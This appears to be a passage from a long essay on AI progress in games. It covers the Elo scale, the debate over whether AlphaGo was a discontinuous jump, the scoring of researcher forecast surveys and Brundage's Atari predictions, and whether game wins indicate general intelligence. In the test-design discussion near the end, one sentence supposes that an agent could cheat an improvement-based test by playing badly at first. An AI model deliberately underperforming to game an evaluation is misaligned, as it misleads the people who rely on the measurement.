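Critics replied that steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in another unit. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so chess programs, which gained 50 points a year, multiplied their odds by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, each year. In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten agreed that the two scales make identical predictions and that changing the units can turn any straight line into an exponential curve. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it and because the U.S. federation's classes of players are evenly spaced, each 200 points wide. The even spacing is a weak reason, since the federation defines those classes by rating.

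No chess result can settle this dispute, because both scales predict the same results. An intelligence explosion would depend on the extent to which better machines speed up research, which chess ratings do not measure. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues more broadly that predictions of such an explosion rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not adequately supported.

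The choice of scale does not affect the size of a jump when it is measured in years. A program that is four years ahead of a straight-line trend in Elo ratings is also four years ahead of the matching exponential curve.

Felten expected progress to level off soon on either scale, because programs were approaching perfect play. A program that makes a mistake on one move in a hundred will play at least half of its 50-move games without a mistake. If it draws those games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, it will still score at least 25%, which puts it no more than about 200 rating points behind. Felten cited research by Regan that suggests a rating of around 3600 for perfect play, and he put AlphaZero at about 3500. A slowdown near that limit would be due to chess itself and would not show that extra computing power had stopped being useful.

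### How early AlphaGo came

AI Impacts' completed studies of jumps do not cover Go, but the same method works for it. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, who also study how AI might develop, Paul Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year before AlphaGo. The table applies that rate to DeepMind's ratings. It starts from 2012 because the older programs improved by only about one grade between that year and AlphaGo's first win.

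| Program | Elo gain since 2012 | Progress at the old rate | Time elapsed | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | About 1,200 | 6 years | 3½ years | 2 to 3 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | About 3,200 | 16 years | 5 years | 11 |

By this measure, AlphaGo reached professional level only slightly ahead of the trend. Most of the sudden gain came over the next two years, and much of it was beyond the level of the best humans. So Go programs passed human players fairly gradually, but AlphaGo then went on to beat them by a huge margin.

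Christiano thought that 11 years was somewhat too high. At least two of those years came from extra hardware during play, and ratings based on a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to exaggerate the gaps between them. Correcting for both left him with seven to nine years, although his final best guess was about ten. AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years or more as substantial, so even Christiano, who expects gradual progress, puts AlphaGo Zero on the borderline. However, the threshold applies to a single event, and DeepMind made this gain over several versions.

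Christiano first measured the gain in handicap stones. Yudkowsky objected that somebody could have picked that unit after the fact to make progress look predictable. Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, about 230, and that the graph he relied on dated from 2014.

### AlphaGo's hardware, data and staff

The day before Lee's match, Brundage argued that people should adjust for AlphaGo's hardware, data and staff before crediting the ideas behind it. DeepMind had published ratings for versions of different sizes, which show how much the hardware mattered.

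| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly fewer than 48 CPUs, no GPUs | 1929 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | About 2200 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | Well over 3000 |

The smallest AlphaGo was only about 270 rating points ahead of Crazy Stone, little more than a year's progress at the rate Go programs had already been improving. Brundage thought the latest experimental version of Zen might have been as strong as the smallest AlphaGo. The largest AlphaGo used the same methods, but its extra processors raised its play from amateur to professional strength.

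Crazy Stone would probably not have done as well with the same hardware. The 63% win rate reported for MoGo in 2008 implies that each doubling of computing power added about 92 Elo points. Forty times as many CPUs is 5.3 doublings, or roughly 490 points, which would have brought Crazy Stone to about 2400. This rough estimate ignores the GPUs, which Crazy Stone could not use, but it suggests that hardware alone would have closed less than half of the gap to the largest version of AlphaGo.

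New ideas can also determine how much extra hardware helps. According to *The Curve of Capability*, some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s did not improve on faster computers because they relied on hand-written knowledge. Monte Carlo tree search allowed programs to benefit from faster computers, and AlphaGo's neural networks made GPUs useful too. It is therefore hard to say how much of AlphaGo's gain came from ideas and how much from hardware.

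A graph of the best program each year shows only playing strength, so a sudden increase in spending can look like a new idea. For decades, the graph for Go showed what very small teams could do with ordinary computers. Then DeepMind put a much larger team and cluster on the problem, and playing strength jumped. DeepMind could use 280 GPUs at once. If processors doubled in speed every two years, one GPU would take about 16 years to become that powerful.

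The size of such a jump also depends on when someone decides to fund the work. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same methods might have gone directly from amateur to superhuman level. Those methods probably could not have reached superhuman level on the hardware of 10 or 20 years earlier.

The adjustment for data turned out to matter less. Brundage said nobody would know how much AlphaGo depended on human games until DeepMind trained a version purely by self-play. DeepMind later showed with AlphaGo Zero that human games were unnecessary.

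Staff mattered more, although only one or two people had built Facebook's program, which gained two or three grades in a few months and reached a solid 5 dan. Several groups had part of the right idea by early 2016, but DeepMind had by far the most people and hardware. Some of its researchers, including David Silver and Aja Huang, already knew a great deal about Go programs.

### One insight or a neglected game

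Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, makes the best-known case that Go shows how sudden progress can be. "Foom" is slang for an extremely fast rise in one AI system's abilities. Yudkowsky had debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to advance by slowly accumulating knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero ran on only four of Google's AI chips and used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, yet it surpassed human players within days.

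Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to far superhuman play in about two years. He had expected the fastest gains to come from AI systems that improve their own design, but AlphaGo Zero made its gains without redesigning itself. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

His argument is compatible with AlphaGo having added only a little to existing AI technology, because that little was enough to break the trend in playing strength. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he points out that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. If he is right, research can progress steadily without the resulting systems improving steadily.

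Christiano thinks there was room for a jump because so few people had been trying to improve Go programs. When a technology becomes valuable, companies spend heavily on it and find most of the improvements one at a time. He argues that new inventions therefore tend to start small, and progress becomes steadier as an industry grows around them. For example, the Wright brothers' aeroplane was a breakthrough, but aeroplanes had to improve a lot before they mattered much. On this view, a jump in Go is little reason to expect one in more valuable kinds of AI, where investment is already high.

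Yudkowsky doubts that investors are so reliable. He noted that even heavily traded financial markets can react late and sharply to news that was already available. He also suggested the atomic bomb as an example of a sudden, important advance, and Christiano agreed that it was close to the limit of what he found plausible. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight of explosive, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. AlphaGo's jump likewise looks smaller after accounting for hardware.

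Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts add that large jumps are rare in technology generally, so one example should not change expectations for AI very much. They say they would expect more jumps if recent AI progress included a substantial one on a problem that people had already worked on. The ten-year jump that Christiano attributes to AlphaGo Zero nearly meets that condition, but it is unclear whether a few small teams had done enough earlier work for it to count.

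Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to a single big earthquake, which should not much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. He also considered Go too narrow to be much evidence about AI that could transform the economy. A Go program, like most software products, does one thing, and one breakthrough can transform it. An AI system that could replace most workers would need to be good at nearly everything they do, and a whole economy depends on thousands of separate improvements. This is a strong objection to generalizing from Go to AI as a whole, but it does not show that progress in Go itself was gradual.

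### Evidence that would separate the two views

DeepMind's internal record would be the most direct evidence. Issawiki's questions about it are whether playing strength also jumped inside the company, how many designs the team tried, and how good the second-best one was. If the team improved the program in many small steps, outsiders saw a jump mainly because they saw only the finished version. If one change accounted for most of the gain, Yudkowsky's view would be more convincing.

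The two main design changes in the AlphaGo Zero paper, a newer type of network and the merging of the policy and value networks, together produced about as much progress as six years at the old rate. Neither change depended on a larger budget or more training games. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a few design changes can produce large gains. But researchers had developed the newer type of network for recognising images, a field with far more people and money. That fits Christiano's claim that Go had been neglected, since it gained so much from an idea already available elsewhere.

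Experiments could separate the effects of ideas and hardware more clearly. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. Issawiki quotes a more ambitious proposal from AI Impacts to have people who know only what researchers knew about neural networks in the 1970s or 1980s try to match modern results on modern computers. If they came close, hardware would explain most of the progress since then.

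Hanson proposed two further tests. The first was whether two big jumps happened in a row, which would be much stronger evidence than one. The second was whether citations were concentrated in fewer papers in machine learning than in other fields, as they should be if progress in machine learning depends on a few huge advances. He expected no large difference. But he acknowledged that the citation test would not work if citations depended only on a paper's rank within its field, because the top papers would then get the same share of citations however large their advances were.

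## What researcher surveys and trend lines predicted for games, scored

The famous remarks about chess and Go are a poor guide to how well people forecast. A survey is a fairer test if many people answer the same dated questions and somebody later scores every answer. AI researchers have answered such questions about games in several surveys since 2016.

### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, a team led by Katja Grace and John Salvatier sent a survey to researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact questions and fuller figures.

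The survey listed 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, seven of them about playing games. For each of four tasks chosen at random, people estimated when it would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This wording let people forecast what AI could do without guessing what companies would find interesting. But it makes the forecasts hard to score, because if no lab tries a task, we can't tell whether one could have done it.

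The survey also asked the question in two ways. One group gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other group gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows the median answers for the game tasks.

| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Date | Other group's chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Mid-2019 | 70% |
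| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | Mid-2020 | 90% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 5 | Mid-2021 | 55% |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | Mid-2021 | 40% |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | 8.5 | Late 2024 | 10% |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | Mid-2026 | 50% |
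| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes | 10 | Mid-2026 | 25% |

AI Impacts' page repeats the poker figures for StarCraft in the last column, apparently by mistake. The 55% comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reprinted the data.

The two groups' answers should have matched, but often did not. For Go, the first group gave a 50% chance within eight and a half years, while the second gave only a 10% chance within ten years. Because nobody knows which way of asking gives better forecasts, Grace and colleagues combined the groups by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. This moved the 50% date for Go to 17.6 years after the survey and the date for a random computer game to 12.4 years, but changed the other five dates by less than two years.

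The medians also come from small samples. Only 24 researchers answered the StarCraft question, 12 in each group, so replacing two or three of them could have changed the median date noticeably.

### How the Brier score works

In February 2023 Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the first group's answers on all 32 tasks. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

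Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, because every forecast is off by 0.5, and the square of 0.5 is 0.25.

The survey was about six and a half years old by then. Since "feasible" allowed a lab up to a year to do the task, Levermore used the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey and checked whether anyone had publicly done each task by February 2023. For poker, the median respondent's forecast reached 90% at exactly five and a half years. Levermore counted the task as done, so poker added (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. For Angry Birds, the forecast passed 50% at four years but didn't reach 90% until six, so he counted it as 50%. No program had beaten the best players, so Angry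 Birds added (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.

The average for these two tasks is 0.13. If poker had failed as well, its squared gap would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01. Squaring the gaps penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one.

### A good total made of two errors

Levermore found a Brier score of 0.21 over the 32 tasks. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of them, and estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. So the respondents were not far too optimistic or pessimistic overall.

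The survey was much less good at predicting which tasks would be achieved. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 would be, and gave every task the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks would give about 0.27 on average. Levermore reported 0.31, which makes the survey look better by comparison, but that figure came from a single shuffle. The respondents evidently knew something about the order in which tasks would be achieved, but they lost most of that advantage on six tasks that were achieved even though the rounded forecasts gave them only a 10% chance. Those six account for about 70% of the total penalty.

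Levermore warned that he had rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the survey asked for, which he thought made the respondents look somewhat worse. The rounding made little difference, since drawing straight lines between each task's three points instead gives a score of 0.22.

The same straight lines imply that respondents expected AI to achieve about three of the seven game tasks and about six of the other 25 by the cut-off. Levermore counted one game task, poker, and nine of the others. The total was nearly right because the two errors offset each other. He concluded that AI had moved faster than forecast in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

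### Disputes over the rulings

The score depends on 32 yes-or-no rulings, and readers disagreed with several of them. Levermore first ruled that machines had achieved the StarCraft task but not the task of explaining their moves in computer games. He reversed both rulings after readers objected, and the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole increase came from the task about explaining moves, which had a forecast of 10%. The StarCraft reversal had no effect because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

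The evidence for that second reversal was weak. ChatGPT could give plausible reasons for moves in chess and Scrabble, although it also began to make illegal chess moves. These reasons may have nothing to do with why a program chose a move. In Levermore's defence, the survey required only an explanation that would feel complete to a layman.

Other objections concerned tasks outside games. One survey task was to write a sorting program when given only a specification and some examples. Levermore accepted Codex, a code-writing model whose training data included many sorting programs, because he took "given only" to limit what the system receives when it does the task. Some readers thought this broke the rules. Some also thought machines could not yet transcribe speech as well as people in noisy places, and others were surprised that he did not count a good high-school essay as done, since ChatGPT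 was already out.

Changing whether a task with a 10% forecast counts as achieved moves the overall score by (0.81 − 0.01)/32, or 0.025. If the readers were right about code and transcription but wrong about the essay, the score would fall to 0.16. If they were right only about the essay, and Levermore also should have counted the Atari task, it would rise to 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for every task. The survey's score is therefore too uncertain to show whether the researchers were good or ordinary forecasters.

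Levermore counted a task as done only if somebody had done it and publicly reported it, which he acknowledged was stricter than the survey's definition. This rule affects games more than most tasks, because companies have commercial reasons to improve transcription or coding but hardly any reason to keep working on a video game after the publicity has passed.

### What happened to the seven game tasks

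All seven 50% dates in the table have passed. Based on the public record, two of the tasks can be counted as done. Well-organised attempts at two others fell short, and few or no people seriously attempted the remaining three in the form the survey described.

The poker forecast was almost exactly right. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in July 2019, three years after the survey. Zhang and colleagues count this as meeting the milestone, although Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker. AI Impacts' *Atari early* points out that the series includes several forms of poker, and Pluribus played only one. The main event is no-limit hold'em, but usually at larger tables. Luck also matters so much in a single tournament that a good amateur occasionally wins and the best player in the world usually loses, so "well enough to win" has no precise meaning.

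Agent57 succeeded in the 57 standard Atari games in March 2020, about six years before the 50% date. The median forecast had given the task only a 10% chance within five years. Levermore counted it as not done, and Agent57 did not literally play all of the hundreds of games Atari made. But AI Impacts explains that researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from 123 suitable games. A program that could play all 57 could probably learn the rest within a year, which is all that "feasible" required. Zhang and colleagues also count the milestone as met, and this seems the better judgment.

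StarCraft is the clearest case of a large lab trying and falling short, because AlphaStar never showed that it could beat the very best players. Zhang and colleagues write that AlphaStar used video input, as the survey required, but it received information about the units directly from the game. Nobody had publicly shown a stronger program by early 2023. The task may well have been feasible anyway, since a program without AlphaStar's speed limits might have beaten anyone, though many players would have called it unfair.

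The forecasters were most wrong about Angry Birds, in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. They considered it one of the easiest tasks on the list and gave programs a 90% chance of beating the best players within six years. Programs compete every year in a contest that includes a match against people, but according to Zhang and colleagues the best humans were still ahead in 2022. University teams with modest computing power have won the contest in most years, so one possible explanation is that no large lab made a serious attempt. The organisers suggested another, that deep learning is poorly suited to the game when a program can see only the video. These explanations could both be true. The failures of small teams are only weak evidence about what a large lab could have done.

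The Go task required a program to beat the best players after practising only as much as they had. A program had already beaten Lee Sedol, but without that limit. Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games, according to the survey, and AlphaGo Zero played about 100 times as many in its first three days. Self-play makes extra games easy to generate, so a lab that wants a strong Go program has no reason to stop at 50,000. A failure to meet this milestone by late 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that AI could not have met it.

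People worked on learning Atari games from less play, but the survey's limit of 20 minutes was extreme. In 2017 a DeepMind program called Rainbow matched an earlier program's final score after about 10 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 46 hours of play, or roughly 140 times the limit. Levermore found no public success by 2023, so the forecast of mid-2021 was probably too early.

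By Levermore's cut-off, nobody had publicly passed the last task either, which was to play a randomly chosen computer game after ten minutes' practice. It is also the vaguest of the seven tasks. To test this, somebody would first have to decide which games to draw from, find novices to compare with, and set a limit on how much a program may have learned from other games. The survey allowed training on other games, which makes the task more realistic for a general-purpose model than for a program like Agent57, which learns each game from scratch.

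The rulings on the five unmet tasks date from 2022 and 2023. AI has improved greatly since, so a large lab might now manage some of them within a year, even if nobody has demonstrated it.

### The same games in later surveys

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in the autumn of 2019 and used forecasts from 296 researchers. They asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible. Answers to this question are easier to score, but respondents have to predict what labs will want to do as well as what they can do.

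For Atari, the combined 2019 forecast gave a 50% chance of success by 2024. Agent57 appeared five or six months after most people had answered. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance of success within one year was 10%. The 2019 forecast was closer than the earlier one, but researchers asked only months before the result still did not expect it so soon.

The date also depends on how one combines the answers. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that define each person's curve, instead of averaging the curves. Their method put the 2016 respondents' forecast for the Atari milestone in late 2033, compared with 2026 for the simple median and about 2025 for Grace and colleagues' method. For poker, the same change moved the forecast from 2019 or 2020 to mid-2021. Anyone who claims that researchers were "six years late" on Atari therefore needs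 to specify which of these numbers they are using.

In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the forecast date for the Angry Birds milestone moved from the middle of 2020 in the 2016 survey to late 2022 in the 2019 survey. More than three years had passed, but the milestone was only about a year closer. Forecasts for Go, which usually put success ten years away, had slipped in the same way.

The totals across all milestones hide most of these misses. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 answers implied about four successes by the start of 2022, with a 95% range of one to seven, and they counted two. The 2019 answers implied between one and two, and they counted one. Both results are consistent with the forecasts, but ranges this wide would have been consistent with almost any result except a very large number of successes.

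Later surveys reused the 2016 list of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these surveys, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. The survey included all 32 tasks from 2016, even those that programs had already done. Researchers therefore had to estimate how many years remained until a program could play poker as well as Pluribus had in 2019, or beat the Atari testers as Agent57 had in 2020. They put every game task ten years away or less.

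The 2023 forecasts were earlier than those in a 2022 survey for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The average date moved a year earlier, and more than a year had passed between the surveys, so the expected wait shrank by about two years. Readers of the 2022 data noticed that some tasks Levermore had counted as already done were still years away according to the median answers.

Some of this probably reflects ignorance, since few machine-learning researchers follow Atari programs or poker, and each received questions at random instead of choosing a familiar topic. But the survey method exaggerates the effect. Grace and colleagues fitted each set of answers with a curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the combined forecast always lies in the future, even if most respondents believe that a lab has already done the task. The wording "how many years until" also implies that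 the task is still open. Some respondents may also have applied a stricter standard, such as winning an actual World Series event.

### Brundage's Atari trend lines

Miles Brundage forecast Atari scores by extrapolating from past results. In April 2016 he plotted the best average scores a single program had reached across several dozen games, as percentages of a human tester's score. He drew a straight line and an exponential curve through the points, and in May he predicted a median score of 190% to 250% by the end of the year.

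The following January, Brundage found two new DeepMind results near the bottom and the top of this range, and he considered the forecast about right. In his later review, however, he put the best median for 2016 at only about 150% for programs that used the same settings in every game. The figure of about 250% came from programs with settings tuned for each game, so the forecast came true only if those programs count.

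Brundage made more forecasts for 2017, with probabilities, and scored them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). The table shows the ones about Atari.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best median score between 300% and 500% | 80% | 434% |
| Best median score between 400% and 500% | 60% | 434% |
| Best mean score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | Above 1,500% |
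| An earlier program's score from 5% of the data | 70% | Came true |
| More than 120% in Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | Missed |

The 434% came from Ape-X, a program in which many copies play at once and send their most useful experiences to a central learner. Ape-X used far more computing power than the programs behind the trend. Among programs with resources similar to those, Rainbow had the best median, 223%, which was well below the forecast range. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped Brundage judge the results, thought all three score forecasts would have failed if programs had been limited to that level of computing power.

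Brundage had set no such limit, so his forecasts were right as written. He extended the trend in the best published scores, which, like the trend in chess ratings, rose partly because researchers kept using more computing power.

Brundage calculated an overall Brier score of 0.22, including forecasts about speech recognition and other topics. His calculation includes one forecast he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21, the same as Levermore's figure for the survey, though the two lists of questions are too different for the match to mean much. Under Bellemare's stricter comparison, the three Atari score forecasts would have failed and the score would have been 0.30.

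A score is easier to interpret when other people have answered the same questions. Brundage notes that in forecasting tournaments, many people answer the same questions, which vary in difficulty. Neither his forecasts nor the surveys had such a comparison. The closest one for games is the Foresight Exchange's 1997 odds on a computer Go champion, which cover only one question.

Brundage found that his forecasts were more accurate when he extended measured trends than when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a topic was. All his errors were overestimates of progress. One forecast was still open when he wrote the review. He had given a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so in private matches shortly before the deadline, but a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the total whether or not the event happens.

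Brundage's only wrong prediction on Atari was for Montezuma's Revenge, one of the hardest games, where points are rare. One run of a program had already scored well above 120% in 2016, and he expected others to do so reliably within a year. They did not, because the 2016 result depended on lucky random choices early in training. The survey's prediction for the whole set of Atari games was too late.

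A trend in the median score could not have given the right date for either. The median is the score in the middle game, so a program can have a median of 434% while scoring nothing in a dozen games. "All Atari games" depends on the program's worst game, where the score was still close to zero in 2017.

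## What winning a game shows about wider ability

Many people cared about when a machine would become champion because they expected such a machine to be good at much more than the game. They reasoned that people need intelligence to play chess well, so a machine that beats the best players must be intelligent too.

In 1989, Kasparov beat Deep Thought in a two-game match. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) quotes him as saying afterwards that a computer able to beat the world champion "can read the best books in the world", write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. He thought no computer could do all this, so he concluded that none would beat the champion.

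The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar guess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote that programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent and have moods. In a passage Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, such a program, when asked to play, might answer "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry". Hofstadter believed that real intelligence requires the ability to step back from a task and examine it, and that nobody could limit a program to chess if it had that ability.

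Others drew bold conclusions after Deep Blue won. In an article titled "Be Afraid", the columnist Charles Krauthammer compared the machine to an ape that had just straightened its back. According to Hoekenga, Krauthammer also suggested that Deep Blue had passed a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because Kasparov had suspected that people chose some of its moves.

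### A good test for people can be a bad test for machines

A win is evidence of general intelligence only if a narrow machine, one that can do nothing else, would have been unlikely to win. Probability theory gives the exact relation:

odds after the win = odds before × (chance that a general machine wins) / (chance that a narrow machine wins)

Suppose the odds that a new machine is generally intelligent are 1 to 99, and that such a machine would have an even chance of beating the champion. If a narrow machine's chance is one in a thousand, a win multiplies the odds by 500, to about 5 to 1 in favour. If a narrow machine also has an even chance, a win leaves the odds at 1 to 99. Kasparov and Hofstadter in effect assumed that a narrow machine had almost no chance.

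That assumption is reasonable for people. A human champion learns chess with the same memory, concentration and judgment used for other things, so a high rating is some evidence of those abilities. The evidence is limited because much of chess skill is knowledge of chess. The psychologist Neil Charness followed one player from weak amateur to leading Canadian master over nine years, and Hoekenga reports that the player analysed positions no more extensively at the end than at the beginning. He had improved by learning more positions and strategy.

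Deep Blue matched the best human players by a different method. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found in 1938 that top players examined no more possibilities than the players just below them, but examined better ones. Deep Blue relied on examining enormous numbers of possibilities. Its 480 special-purpose chips could generate and score chess positions but had no other use. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer even an elementary question about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

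Kasparov found it hard to tell from Deep Blue's moves whether calculation or intelligence had produced them. In a game he lost in 1996, the machine gave up a pawn, and he wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every possible move until it won the pawn back six moves later.

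### Better scores without better science

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. He hoped that researchers would discover general principles by studying chess. John McCarthy shared this hope, but complained that computer chess had become "more of a sport than a vehicle for science" (McCarthy, 1988). He thought that too much of the work was a search for faster hardware and programming tricks, and that most of the programs never led to a scientific article.

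A month after Deep Blue's win, McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if all geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910, producing some science but mainly very fast flies. He named three things human players do that chess programmers had given up on or never managed to reproduce. People consider only promising moves. They quickly reject a move if it resembles one that has already failed in a similar position. They also divide the board into regions, analyse each partly by itself, and then consider how the regions affect one another.

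McCarthy proposed a test of the last ability, dividing the board into parts. On a board of 8 by 32 squares, he expected people to play almost as well as on a normal one, while existing kinds of program would be unable to search deeply. This is a better argument than calling Deep Blue's method unintelligent, because it includes a prediction of where the method will fail. But McCarthy also wrote that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary for Go", and AlphaGo has no separate step that does so. Its networks may have learned something equivalent, but nobody had to work out how to program it.

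Chess programmers had made much the same complaint. In the 1991 panel discussion by Levinson and colleagues, Jonathan Schaeffer said that most work on chess programs was "engineering, not science". Faster programs played better, so programmers had more reason to speed up a move generator by 10% than to spend years on a program that could learn.

Later contests had the same problem. Togelius describes a car-racing competition in which the early winners trained neural networks to keep the car on the track. In later years, most of the best entrants steered with simple hand-written rules and used learning only for the shape of the track. The cars got faster, but Togelius thought the result had little to do with intelligence in general.

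### Chollet's measure

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a fixed task is, by itself, a poor measure of intelligence. Developers can reach almost any level of skill, he wrote, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs contests based on his work, makes the same argument.

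Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that training on the practice cases would not supply. Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would solve the task. He then weights the result by the value of the skill reached and averages it over possible courses of training and a wide range of tasks.

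Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9, their scores are 1 and 0.5. A program that has memorised the answers scores zero, because it can reach the required skill only when the test contains nothing new.

AlphaGo Zero was a stronger player than Lee Sedol, but it had played about 100 times as many games, so Lee had learned far more from each one. This comparison is not quite fair to the program, because Lee had also learned from teachers, books and his experience outside Go.

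Nobody can calculate the full formula, since there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore created a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little.

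As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues, the puzzles may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. This is the original objection to chess again, although many different rules are harder to prepare for than one game. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles can differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold, so accuracy alone misses large differences between systems. But that comparison is about running costs, and Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out the cost of computing.

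Efficiency also matters less for some purposes than for others. Chollet's measure is the right one for judging whether a system could master an unfamiliar job with little help. Skill may matter more for predicting what AI will do to an existing job, because a company pays for the training once and can then copy the trained system as often as it likes.

### Many unseen games

Another remedy is to keep games but test each program on many of them. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, started from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence as

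Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments count more, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of the weight.

This measure has two practical defects. No procedure can calculate K in general, and the formula ignores time, so an agent that needed a billion years per move would score as well as a fast one that made the same moves. Schaul and colleagues replaced K with

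length of the game's description + log(time needed to run it)

Anyone can calculate this, because the description no longer has to be the shortest possible. The proposed test draws games at random, favoring simple and fast ones, and averages the agent's results. The average becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

Each agent would get a fixed amount of time per game and decide when to stop practising and start scored play. Rewards earned in practice would not count. If the test rewarded improvement instead, an agent could cheat by playing badly at first, and if every attempt counted, it would have a reason to avoid useful experiments.

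Competitions have put part of this idea into practice. At the 1991 panel, David Wilkins of the research institute SRI International proposed a tournament that would stop people from tailoring evaluation functions to one game. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) announced an open competition with a $10,000 prize, in which a program receives a game's rules in a formal language and has to play without human help. The competition became a regular event, and *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) credits it with reviving interest in general methods.

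Togelius helped to design a similar contest for video games. Entrants can practise on about 60 games, but the organisers score their programs on ten that nobody else has seen. This prevents entrants from tuning their programs to the test games, as they can with Atari games, which everyone knows in advance. After each contest, the test games join the practice set, so somebody has to write new ones. Togelius hopes that software will eventually generate them.

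A win in such a contest is better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's win, because the programmers could not prepare for the particular games. But the games still resemble one another. Togelius's games, for example, all involve objects moving in two dimensions, in the style of early-1980s arcade games. Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't require a program to learn from earlier games, has done very well at them. A win is therefore fairly good evidence of breadth within a family of games, but weak evidence of ability at tasks with no clear rules or score.

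### General methods and general systems

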